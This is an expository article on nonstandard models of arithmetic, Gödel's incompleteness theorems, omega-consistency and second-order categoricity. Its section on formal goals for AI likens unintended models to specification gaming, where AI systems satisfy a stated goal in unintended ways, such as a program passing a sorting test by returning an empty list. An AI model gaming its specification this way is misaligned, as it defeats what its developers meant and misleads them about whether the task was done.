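# Nonstandard Models and the Gap Between What an AI's Formal Goal Says and What Was Meant

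## What are a formal theory, a model and an intended model?

In mathematical logic, a formal theory is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with every sentence that can be proved from them. A model of the theory is a structure of objects and relations in which all the axioms are true. Whoever writes the axioms usually has one structure in mind, the intended model, but the axioms may be true in other structures too. As a result, a theory of arithmetic can be free of contradiction and still prove, falsely, that a certain proof exists. In *PA is consistent*, the logician Solovay (2004) gives an example that takes the usual axioms for the whole numbers and adds the false sentence that those axioms lead to a contradiction. If the usual axioms are free of contradiction, so is the enlarged theory.

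People who state an AI system's goal formally also rely on the statement to capture what they meant. We need some logic before we can answer whether it can fail to do so in the same way.

### Language, proof and truth in a structure

The language of arithmetic in *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2019) has a name for zero and symbols for successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and "less than". It also has the equals sign, variables, and the logical vocabulary "not", "and", "if … then", "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). With S for successor, 1 is written S0 and 2 is written SS0. The language is first-order, which means that "for all x" ranges only over individual objects. In second-order logic, "for all" can also range over collections of objects.

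A proof is a finite list of formulas. Each line is either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines, such as the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system partly by the requirement that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms and check each use of a rule. A computer can therefore decide whether a given list is a proof, whatever the symbols stand for.

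What the symbols stand for depends on a structure, which supplies a domain of objects and assigns an object, operation or relation to each symbol. Zach distinguishes the symbol ×, a mark in the language, from multiplication, an operation on numbers, and only the structure connects them. A sentence can be true in one structure and false in another. For example, "0 is not the successor of anything" is true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but false of the integers, where 0 comes directly after −1.

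The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers, which can each be reached from 0 in finitely many steps. Zach calls it "the model we want to talk about". The strings "", "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, with "add one more a" as the successor, have exactly the same arrangement, and Zach counts that structure as standard too. The intended model is therefore fixed only up to a relabelling of its objects. Problems arise with structures that no relabelling can turn into the ordinary numbers.

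### A loop beside the ordinary numbers

In *Logical Pinpointing*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a writer on AI and rationality, imagines a logician who has never heard of numbers and has to learn what they are one axiom at a time. The logician first learns that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, and pictures two objects, each the successor of the other. The axiom that 0 is not a successor rules this out, but it still allows a structure in which 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2, and 2 leads back to 1. Here 0 and 2 have the same successor, so a further axiom, that numbers with the same successor are the same number, rules out this structure too.

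The chain that starts at 0 must now continue forever without repeating. But the axioms so far allow other chains. Adding an axiom that 0 is the only number without a predecessor rules out any other chain with a starting point, but it still allows separate loops and chains with neither beginning nor end.

Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012) has a loop of three. Beside the ordinary numbers stand three extra objects A, B and C. The successor of A is B, the successor of B is C, and the successor of C is A. Every axiom in the list is true of this structure:

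- Every object has a successor, including A, B and C.
- No two objects share a successor, since A, B and C each come after exactly one object, and that object is also in the loop.
- 0 is the only object that is not a successor.

Nobody who wrote those axioms meant to describe A, B and C. Adding axioms for addition does not necessarily rule out unintended objects. Zach describes a structure with one extra object, a, that is its own successor, and sets every sum that involves a equal to a. The two rules that normally define addition, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), still hold for every object in the structure.

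What removes the loop is induction, the principle that a property of 0 that passes from each number to the next belongs to every number. In a first-order language one cannot speak of all properties at once, so induction takes the form of a schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula φ:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

If φ is true of 0, and if φ is true of Sx whenever it is true of x, then φ is true of everything. For the three-loop, Yudkowsky takes φ(x) to be the formula x ≠ SSSx, which means that x is not the number three steps after itself. The formula holds at 0, because SSS0 is a successor and 0 is not. It also holds at Sx whenever it holds at x. If it failed at Sx, then Sx would equal SSSSx, so x and SSSx would have the same successor. They would then be the same number, and the formula would fail at x too. Both premises of the induction axiom are therefore provable,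 and so is its conclusion that no number equals the number three steps after it. But A equals SSSA, so this instance of induction is false in the structure with the loop, and the structure is not a model of any theory that includes it. The formula x ≠ Sx rules out Zach's object a in the same way, and formulas of the same type rule out loops of any other length.

### Peano arithmetic

The usual first-order theory of the ordinary numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It consists of the induction schema and a handful of basic axioms, which Zach lists in roughly this form:

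- 0 is not a successor: ∀x 0 ≠ Sx.
- Numbers with the same successor are equal: ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y).
- Every number other than 0 is a successor.
- Addition obeys x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- Multiplication obeys x × 0 = 0 and x × Sy = (x × y) + x.
- x < y holds exactly when there is a z with Sz + x = y.

The theory needs no separate axiom saying that every number has a successor, because the symbol S stands for an operation on the whole domain. The addition rules prove 1 + 1 = 2 in two steps. The second rule gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first gives S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0.

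PA has infinitely many axioms because it includes an instance of induction for every formula, but a program can easily recognise them by their form. All of them are true in the standard model. For induction, Zach's argument considers the set of numbers for which a formula φ is true. If the set contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then it contains 1, 2 and every other number that can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, which in the standard model is every number.

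This argument relies on every number being finitely many steps from 0, which is the fact the axioms were supposed to convey. The schema covers only collections that some formula defines. That is enough to exclude every loop, but PA still has nonstandard models, whose extra "numbers" lie on chains that are endless in both directions.

### How numbers encode proofs

PA is a theory about numbers and has no vocabulary for sentences or proofs. In his work on incompleteness, which he published in 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel got around this by giving each of them a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one such code. Each symbol first receives a number of its own: "0" gets 1, the successor symbol gets 2, "=" gets 5. The sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These become the exponents of the first three primes, 2, 3 and 5, and the code of the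 sentence is

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Because every number has only one factorisation into primes, we can also recover the symbols from a code number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. These are the codes for zero and the successor symbol, which together name the number 1 (the encyclopedia writes the successor symbol after its argument). Many numbers encode nothing, and we can identify them with a mechanical check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it also has a code number, usually an enormous one.

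Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. For a theory T, a formula of arithmetic, Prf_T(x, y), is true of two ordinary numbers exactly when x encodes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. As the chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains, if the number n encodes a proof of the sentence with code m, then PA, and even a much weaker theory, proves that it does. If n does not encode such a proof, both theories prove that too.

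A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence whatever, so it is enough to ask about one absurd sentence such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T then becomes a sentence about numbers:

Con(T): ¬∃x Prf_T(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)

The corner brackets stand for the code of the sentence inside them. Con(PA) is the sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". It is true in the standard model exactly when PA is consistent. In a structure with extra "numbers", "no number" covers those too, so the sentence's truth there need not match the facts about actual proofs.

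### Two theorems of Gödel

By the completeness theorem, a first-order theory proves every sentence that is true in all of its models. Equivalently, every consistent first-order theory has a model. If a theory had no model, then 0 = 1 would be true in all of its models, because there would be none in which it failed, and the theory would have to prove it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a consistent theory T contains PA and a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms, then T does not prove Con(T). Zach describes the theorem's effect on the programme of the mathematician David Hilbert, who from 1921 had hoped to secure all of mathematics by using very elementary means to prove its axioms consistent. The theorem limits only what T proves about itself, so a different theory may still prove Con(T). Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, points out that standard set theory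 proves Con(PA) quite easily, by building an infinite set that serves as a model of PA.

The theorem also depends on how one writes the consistency sentence, because two formal definitions can agree on every actual case and still differ in what follows from them. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser devised a different formula for "provable", under which some number encodes a proof of the sentence and no smaller number encodes a proof of its negation. For a consistent theory, this formula picks out exactly the same sentences as the usual one. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory proves the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's formula.

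Together the two theorems show that PA has models other than the intended one. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The completeness theorem implies that any sentence PA does not prove is false in some model of PA, so Con(PA) is false in some model. That model cannot be the ordinary numbers, because no ordinary number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

### Consistent and sound

A theory of arithmetic is sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the standard numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because no structure makes a contradiction true. But a consistent theory can be unsound. Solovay's example is PA together with ¬Con(PA), the sentence that PA is inconsistent. If this theory were inconsistent, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. The theory, which Aaronson calls a "self-hating theory", is therefore consistent, but it proves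 a falsehood because ¬Con(PA) is one of its axioms.

All this assumes that PA is consistent. For anyone who doubts that, Solovay suggests replacing PA with a much weaker theory, the basic axioms without the induction schema. The whole argument then works in primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weak enough that logicians generally treat it as the standard for reasoning that doesn't appeal to completed infinities.

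A sound theory must have the standard numbers as a model, so soundness is defined in terms of the intended model. A consistent theory needs only some model. Consistency can also be defined purely in terms of strings of symbols, without mentioning what the theory is about. A theory is consistent if no proof, meaning a list of formulas that follows the rules, ends in 0 = 1.

### Formal goals for AI systems

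In AI, a specification is a formal statement of what a system is to achieve. It can be a reward function, which gives a numerical score to what the system does, a test that the system's output must pass, a logical formula, or a theorem to prove. As with axioms, anything that satisfies a specification counts, even if it isn't what the author had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists, but tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer can rule it out by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, much as Yudkowsky's logician had to add one axiom after another. Many AI systems have satisfied a stated goal in a way its author did not want, which AI developers call specification gaming.

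The comparison calls for care. *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, argues that unintended models are troubling because little besides the theory itself gives mathematical words their meaning. The name "Fido" refers to a particular dog partly because people have met the dog, but nobody has met a very large number, and counting everyday things uses only the first few. Many AI goals concern files, rooms or robots, which, like Fido, people can encounter directly. Also, one more condition closed the gap in the sorting test, whereas no first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers can rule out the extra ones. The definitions alone don't make it obvious which of these two cases a faulty AI goal resembles.

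## How can a consistent theory prove something false about numbers and proofs?

Every consistent theory has a model, and whatever the theory proves is true in that model. If the model is not the ordinary numbers, the same sentences may be false of the ordinary numbers. Gödel's two theorems show that PA has unintended models, but give little information about what those models contain. A more direct construction, which doesn't use incompleteness, makes the extra "numbers" easier to picture.

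### A number above all the ordinary ones

We can add a new name, c, to the language of PA, along with infinitely many axioms about it: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. No ordinary number satisfies all of them, but the enlarged theory is still consistent. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms, say c > 3, c > 17 and c > 1000. If c names 1001, all of these are true of the ordinary numbers, and so are the axioms of PA. True sentences do not imply a contradiction, so there is no such proof. By the completeness theorem, the enlarged theory therefore has a model.

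The general principle is the compactness theorem: a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. In the model it provides here, all the axioms of PA are true and c names an object greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. This makes it a nonstandard model of PA.

Induction removed the loops, but it does not remove c. Induction could remove c only if some formula were true of the ordinary numbers in the model and of nothing else. Such a formula would be true of 0, and true of Sx whenever it was true of x. By the induction axiom for that formula, it would then be true of everything in the model, including c, so no such formula exists. Artemov (2026) stresses in *Provability of Consistency* that, for this reason, PA has no exact translation of "for all natural numbers". The quantifier ∀x covers everything in the model.

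### Chains without beginning or end

The object c has a successor, which has a successor in turn. Since c is not 0, it also has a predecessor, and so does that predecessor, because no finite number of steps down from c leads to 0. So c lies on a chain that looks like the positive and negative integers:

… c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2 …

The whole chain lies above the ordinary numbers. PA proves, for example, that only 0, 1, 2 and 3 are less than 4, so nothing in the chain can be less than 4.

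If there is one chain, there are others. Since c is greater than every ordinary number n, c + c is greater than every c + n, so it lies on a higher chain. There is also a lower chain. PA proves that every number is even or odd, so some v satisfies v + v = c or v + v + 1 = c. This v can't be an ordinary number, because then c would be one too, and the distance from v up to c is at least v, which is more than any ordinary number of steps. The same argument applies to every chain, so there is no highest or lowest one.

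The same reasoning puts a chain between any two others. If a and b lie on different chains, the distance between them exceeds every ordinary number. Half of that distance does too, so the number halfway between a and b (rounded down if necessary) is on neither chain. The chains are therefore densely ordered, like the rational numbers. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe a chain near every positive fraction of c, such as one third or two thirds. The product c × c lies above all of these.

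Georg Cantor proved that any two countable dense orders with no first or last element are the same up to relabelling. ("Countable" means that one can list the elements as a first, a second, a third and so on.) This settles the order of every countable nonstandard model, which Hazen (2003), in *Order type of denumerable nonstandard models*, writes as

ω + (ω* + ω)·η

Here ω is the order of the ordinary numbers and ω* is the same order reversed, so ω* + ω is a single chain. η is the order of the rationals, with one chain in place of each rational number. Uncountably many countable models share this order but differ in their addition and multiplication, which no program can compute (Tennenbaum's theorem). In uncountable models the chains are also densely ordered, but Galeotti and Löwe (2017), in *Order types of models of reducts of Peano Arithmetic and their fragments*, note that not every dense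 order is possible and that nobody has a general description of those that are.

### Adding a false axiom

A model can contain extra numbers and still agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic. The compactness construction produces such a model if one starts from every sentence true of the ordinary numbers instead of from PA. A theory proves something false about the ordinary numbers when it includes a sentence that is true only in certain nonstandard models. Solovay's example, T = PA + ¬Con(PA), is such a theory. If PA is consistent, so is T, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

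*The Unprovability of Consistency* sketches Gödel's proof of his second incompleteness theorem. Gödel built a sentence G for which PA proves that G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, a calculation would confirm the proof, so PA would also prove "PA proves G", and therefore the negation of G. A consistent PA therefore does not prove G. This argument can be formalised inside PA, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then PA does not prove G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove "PA does not prove G" and therefore G, which would make it inconsistent.

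Written out, the extra axiom of T is

∃x Prf_PA(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)

which means that some number encodes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. But PA also settles by calculation whether any particular number does. As Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, points out, a consistent PA therefore proves all of the following, and so does T:

¬Prf_PA(0, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf_PA(1, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf_PA(2, ⌜0 = 1⌝), …

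A theory is omega-inconsistent if, for some formula φ, it proves ∃x φ(x) and also proves ¬φ(n) for each number n. T does this without contradiction, because refuting ∃x φ(x) would require proving ∀x ¬φ(x), and a finite proof can use only finitely many of the separate cases. In any model of T, any object that satisfies φ is nonstandard.

Aaronson imagines trying to find out which number, X, encodes the alleged proof. T proves that X is greater than 10^500,000, since it rules out each smaller number by calculation. T also proves that X has a successor, that X is even or odd, and anything else that PA proves of all numbers, but it never proves that X equals some number one could write down.

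A theory can also be omega-inconsistent without proving any false sentence of arithmetic. PA with the constant c proves that something equals c and, for each n, that n does not equal c. Every sentence it proves that doesn't contain c is still true of the ordinary numbers.

### What the alleged proof consists of

Let M be a model of T. It contains an object p that satisfies the formula "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". This p cannot be an endless derivation from ordinary axioms alone, such as a few dozen instances of induction, because PA proves the consistency of every finite collection of its own axioms. Andrzej Mostowski published this theorem in 1952.

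The proof of Mostowski's theorem uses partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n, some formula defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, where complexity depends on how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. Given finitely many axioms, we choose n high enough to cover them. PA then proves that the axioms are true in this limited sense, that the rules of proof (suitably arranged) lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains that these arguments need more and more induction axioms as n grows. A single proof can use only finitely many axioms, so the separate arguments do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

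PA proves that each finite collection of its axioms is consistent, and everything PA proves is true in M. The list of axioms used in p must therefore have a nonstandard code. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, infers that at least one item on the list must have a nonstandard code too. Suppose the list includes each axiom only once. If the largest code on it were an ordinary number, the list would consist of finitely many ordinary codes, which Mostowski's theorem excludes. In M, the item with the nonstandard code satisfies the arithmetical formula for "is an axiom of PA", but it is not an axiom of PA or even a formula, because it would have to be infinitely long.

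So what counts as an axiom of PA already differs between the ordinary numbers and M, before we consider what follows from the axioms. Let PA_k be the first k axioms of PA. In M, Con(PA_k) is true for every ordinary number k but false for some larger k, and by induction there is a smallest k for which it is false. Both that k and k − 1 are nonstandard, so even some nonstandardly long lists of axioms are consistent in M. But *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (Hamkins, 2018) shows that for any nonstandard k in a model, one can add new numbers above the existing ones so that PA_k becomes inconsistent in the larger model.

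Artemov calls objects like p "junk proof codes" and concludes that Con(PA) is too strong a statement of consistency, because it rules out junk codes as well as real proofs of 0 = 1. He prefers to express consistency as the infinite list of sentences "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. Using partial truth definitions, he describes a single program that produces a PA-proof of each sentence on the list. He shows that PA proves the program always succeeds, so in this sense PA proves its own consistency.

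Some programs with such a guarantee don't support consistency. Grobner describes one that would succeed even on a number that did encode a proof of 0 = 1, because it could derive the required sentence from the contradiction. Artemov excludes such programs by also requiring an informal proof that actually rules out contradictions. He answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, namely that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's formula does not. That is a fair reply, but the dispute is about what PA can be said to prove about itself, and T still proves something false. For the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) and Artemov's whole list are equivalent, and ¬Con(PA) is false.

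### Why T proves that PA proves everything

A contradiction implies every sentence, and T inherits a version of this. Write Prov(A) for "some number encodes a PA-proof of A". The argument needs two facts, both from *The Unprovability of Consistency*. If PA proves A, then PA also proves Prov(A), since it can check the proof by calculation. And PA proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B), because joining the two proofs and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. Now let X be any sentence:

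1. PA proves 0 = 1 → X.
2. By the first fact, PA proves Prov(0 = 1 → X).
3. By the second fact, PA proves Prov(0 = 1) → Prov(X).
4. Prov(0 = 1) is an axiom of T, so T proves Prov(X).

For example, T proves "PA proves 1 + 1 = 3". T also contains PA, so it proves that 1 + 1 is not 3. Since T is consistent, it does not prove 1 + 1 = 3. Therefore, in T, X does not always follow from "PA proves X", which matters for any agent that treats "PA proves X" as sufficient reason to act on X.

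T also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof from the axioms of PA is a proof from the axioms of T. Oxford University Press' *The consistency of inconsistency claims* points out that adding the true sentence Con(T) to T produces a contradiction, while adding the false sentence ¬Con(T) does not. The article suggests that when we think a theory is consistent but doubt that it is true, we might do better to add the claim that it is inconsistent. This is safer only in that it avoids a contradiction. If we are right that the theory is consistent, the added claim is false.

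### Machines that halt at a nonstandard time

Similar mistakes arise about computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, with unlimited memory, that follows a fixed table of instructions one step at a time. One such machine tests 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and halts if it finds a number that encodes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models* (Gitman, 2016) uses a program of this type. If PA is consistent, the machine runs forever. Yet T proves that it halts, and in a model of T it halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

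We can describe such a run in arithmetic by encoding the machine's successive states as a single number, much as we encode the lines of a proof. "The machine halts" becomes "some number encodes a run that starts correctly, follows the instructions at every step and ends in a halt". In a model of T, a nonstandard number satisfies this description, so every step of the run it encodes follows the machine's rules.

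The natural way to prove in PA that the machine never halts is by induction. The machine is running at time 0, so it remains to show that if it is running at time t, it is still running at t + 1. This is true for every ordinary t. But as *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains, some models have a nonstandard t at which the machine goes from running to halted. PA proves only what is true in all its models, so it does not prove this step.

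A machine that really halts doesn't raise this problem. If it halts at step 97, we can write out its states in order, and PA proves by calculation that each follows from the one before. Every model of PA contains the numbers up to 97 and the code of that run, so the machine halts in every model.

PA also proves that many machines run forever, such as one that moves right at every step. An argument in Aaronson's lecture shows that PA cannot prove this for every machine that runs forever. If it could, a program could decide whether any given machine halts by searching through all PA-proofs until it found a proof that the machine halts or a proof that it doesn't. The search would always end, and its answer would be correct because PA's theorems are all true. But Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it halts.

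The same argument applies to any sound theory whose axioms a program can recognise. Adding true axioms lets us prove more cases, but some always remain unproved. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes a machine that runs forever if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

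Gitman reports a theorem of the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin about another program, which prints nothing when it runs on the ordinary numbers. PA proves that the program prints only finitely many numbers. Yet for any finite set of numbers, PA has a nonstandard model in which the program prints exactly that set. So PA remains consistent if we add the sentence "this program prints 7 and 12, and nothing else", or a similar sentence about any other finite set. All these sentences are false except the one about the empty set.

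### From consistent to sound

In the usual shorthand, a false belief of a theory is a false sentence that it proves. Logicians grade theories by which false beliefs they exclude. For theories that contain PA and stay within its language, the main grades are these:

| The theory is | It cannot have the false belief that | It may still have the false belief that |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | a machine runs forever, when it halts | a machine halts, when it runs forever |
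| omega-consistent (not omega-inconsistent) | a machine halts, when it runs forever | some program on an infinite list prints infinitely many numbers, when none of them does |
| sound | anything false about the ordinary numbers is true | (nothing) |

A consistent theory that includes PA cannot prove a falsehood that a finite calculation would expose. If a machine halts at step 97, PA proves that it does, so a theory that also proved that the machine runs forever would contradict itself. The same goes for any claim about all numbers that has a checkable counterexample. But when a theory wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists, no finite calculation exposes the mistake, because there are always more numbers to check. T proves a false claim of this kind.

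An omega-consistent theory cannot prove that a machine halts when it actually runs forever. A theory that proved this would also prove, by calculation, that the machine has not halted at step 0, at step 1 and so on, which would make the theory omega-inconsistent. Some logicians call a theory 1-consistent if it avoids omega-inconsistency for properties that one can check by calculation. The University of Oxford's *Gödel Incompleteness Theorems*, a set of worked solutions, proves that 1-consistency is stronger than consistency. Its example is PA plus the negation of a Gödel sentence, which is consistent but not 1-consistent.

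Full omega-consistency guarantees the truth of more kinds of theorems, up to a precise limit. For example, if an omega-consistent theory proves that every program on an infinite, computer-generated list prints only finitely many numbers, then this is true. If the fifth program, say, printed infinitely many, the theory would prove that it has a last printing step, but also prove by calculation, for each particular step, that the program prints something later. This would make the theory omega-inconsistent. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) gives the general result that if an omega-consistent theory proves a sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z …", where the rest is checkable by calculation, then the sentence is true.

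A theory can prove a false sentence of the form "there is an x such that for all y there is a z …" without being omega-inconsistent. Suppose a theory falsely proves that some program on the list prints infinitely many numbers. To be omega-inconsistent, it would also have to prove, for each program separately, that the program eventually stops printing. But "this program prints nothing after step 1000" is a claim about all later steps, and such a claim can be true even if the theory doesn't prove it.

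*On Godel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) gives an example that goes back to the logician Georg Kreisel. The example uses an omega-consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and a sentence K that is provably equivalent to "adding K to this theory makes it omega-inconsistent". If K were true, adding it would make the theory omega-inconsistent, but adding a true sentence of K's form ("there is … for all … there is …") to an omega-consistent theory never does that. So K is false, and adding it therefore gives an omega-consistent theory with a false axiom.

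Soundness excludes these errors by definition, but no formula of arithmetic can express it. Formulas of arithmetic can express that a theory is consistent or omega-consistent. If a formula could express that a theory is sound, we could use it to define arithmetical truth, because a sentence is true exactly when adding it to PA produces a sound theory. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

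## Can any set of axioms single out the ordinary numbers?

A sound theory proves only what is true in the standard model, so to define soundness we must be able to say which model that is. One way is to write axioms that have no other model, up to relabelling. Logicians call such a theory categorical. No first-order theory of the ordinary numbers is categorical, even if its axioms include every true sentence of arithmetic. A second-order theory can be, provided that "all collections of numbers" means all of them. Most of the dispute is about whether we may assume that it does.

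### Models of every infinite size

By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as stated in *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh, 2016), any countable first-order theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. Relabelling the objects of a structure doesn't change how many there are, so models of different sizes can't be relabellings of each other. Such a theory is therefore never categorical.

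To prove that there are larger models, we add to PA any number of new names, even uncountably many, and an axiom for each pair of names that they stand for different objects. Any finite part of the enlarged theory mentions only finitely many of the names, and the ordinary numbers can supply different objects for those. By compactness, the whole theory therefore has a model, with at least as many objects as there are names. To cut a model down, we start with a smaller part of it. Whenever a formula "there is an x such that …" is true of objects we have kept, we keep one such x too. Repeating this produces a smaller structure in which the same sentences are true.

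Some sentences that PA doesn't prove, including Con(PA), are true in some of its models and false in others. Toader (2021) makes this point in *On the Categoricity of Quantum Mechanics*, in reply to an argument that having many models doesn't matter because everything PA proves is true in all of them. Such differences are welcome in group theory, which mathematicians value because it describes a pattern that many different structures share, but arithmetic is supposed to be about one structure.

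### Induction over all collections

Second-order logic has variables for collections of objects as well as for objects. With X as such a variable, a single axiom replaces the whole induction schema:

∀X ([X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(Sy))] → ∀y X(y))

Under the new axiom, any collection that contains 0, and contains Sy whenever it contains y, contains everything. The ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model form such a collection. The schema did not apply to this collection because no formula defines it, but the new axiom applies to every collection. So under the new axiom, every object is an ordinary number.

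Second-order Peano arithmetic (PA²) consists of this axiom and the two axioms that 0 is not a successor and that numbers with the same successor are equal. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two models of PA² are the same up to relabelling. Suppose the models have zeros 0 and 0′ and successor operations S and S′. We make 0′ a partner of 0 and, whenever x′ is a partner of x, S′x′ a partner of Sx. There are no other partners.

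The collection of objects in the first model that have exactly one partner contains 0, because 0 is not a successor and so gets no partner by the second rule. If the collection contains x, it also contains Sx, because x is the only object whose successor is Sx, and so Sx can get a partner only through x. By induction, the collection contains every object in the first model. The same argument in the other direction shows that every object in the second model is the partner of exactly one object in the first. Relabelling each object as its partner therefore turns the first model into the second.

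Structures that differ only in their labels make the same sentences true. So every sentence of arithmetic is either true in all models of PA² or false in all of them. In this sense, each true sentence of arithmetic is a consequence of PA², including Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

### Yudkowsky's case for second-order logic

Yudkowsky's imaginary logician in *Logical Pinpointing* stops the lesson at this point. Even axioms for addition are unnecessary, because second-order logic lets us refer to "every relation that works like addition", and every meaningful statement about numbers now has a truth value. The dialogue begins with the question of what "2 + 2 = 4" is about, since nobody can reach the number 2 by following causes and effects, as one can reach an apple. Yudkowsky answers that axioms determine what the word "number" refers to. Theorems about numbers then apply to apples in a bowl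 as long as the apples behave as the axioms require, with none appearing or vanishing.

Yudkowsky, who is partly interested in which logic an AI should use, also connects second-order logic with what one expects to observe. In some models of PA, the machine that halts if it finds a PA-proof of 0 = 1 does halt, at a nonstandard time, so PA alone cannot prove that it runs forever. But someone who believes that PA is consistent and that every moment is finitely many steps from the start expects never to see it halt. No first-order theory can express this belief about time.

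One might object that first-order set theory gives the same prediction, since it proves Con(PA). Yudkowsky replies that the same person also expects never to see a machine find a contradiction in set theory, a prediction that set theory, if consistent, can't prove. The same is true of every stronger theory the person comes to trust. He thinks all these predictions come from a single belief, that time contains only standard moments. He also finds it implausible that time would obey the infinitely many axioms of the induction schema without a common reason.

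No observation could settle this, because the machine is still running at every step anyone could reach, and even PA + ¬Con(PA) proves this for each such step. The difference lies in the general expectation, which may be expressible in first-order terms after all. Yudkowsky concedes that a fully formal version of his reasoning might look just like believing in a first-order set theory, and that he doesn't yet know how to make an AI reason this way.

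### Landsburg's objection

The economist Steven Landsburg replied in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), on his blog The Big Questions. He points out that the uniqueness of the model is a theorem whose proof needs a good deal of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers only by taking sets for granted. Landsburg sees no gain in that, since people studied numbers for thousands of years before they studied sets. He also doubts that one could teach numbers to a logician who didn't already understand them, because anyone who understands proofs understands sequences of steps, and so already knows a lot about numbers.

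The objection is stronger because collections of numbers are harder to understand than numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) notes that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle how many subsets an infinite set has. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, suspect for similar reasons that the phrase "all collections of numbers" may have no fully definite meaning. If so, second-order induction uses a less clear idea to explain a fairly clear one.

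Landsburg thinks that numbers simply exist and that we grasp them directly by intuition. This avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain how intuition lets us grasp them, and we can't write an intuition into a list of axioms. Dedekind's theorem still has some value for people who accept talk of collections. It guarantees that if they agree about which collections there are, they also agree about which objects are numbers.

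### Henkin models

In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin described another way to interpret second-order sentences. A Henkin model has a domain of objects and a stock of collections of those objects, and "for all X" covers only the collections in the stock. The stock must contain every collection that a formula of the language defines, but it can leave out others. A model is full if its stock contains every collection of objects in the domain. Dedekind's theorem is about full models, and his proof fails for models that are not full.

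The method that worked for PA also gives a Henkin model of PA² with nonstandard numbers. We treat numbers and collections as two sorts of object in a first-order theory, add the name c and its axioms, and apply compactness. In the resulting model, c names a number larger than every ordinary number. The model's stock of collections can't include the collection of ordinary numbers, which contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but not c. The induction axiom is still true in the model because it covers only the collections in the stock.

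Henkin also proved that the usual rules of second-order proof yield exactly the sentences that are true in all Henkin models, which is a completeness theorem. So we can't tell from the proofs alone whether "all collections" means every collection. Solovay's example also carries over to PA². If PA² is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the sentence that PA² is inconsistent. The resulting theory has a Henkin model but no full model, and it proves the false statement that a contradiction can be derived from PA².

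A defender of second-order logic can reply that only full models count. Button (2018), in *Mathematical internal realism*, argues that this leads to a regress. To explain what makes a model full, the defender needs the concept of all the collections that could be formed from given objects. If we acquire such concepts by learning a theory, as Button assumes, the theory that conveys this one also has unintended interpretations. Ruling those out takes a further theory, so each explanation relies on the kind of understanding it was supposed to provide. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued generally that any such explanation is "just more theory".

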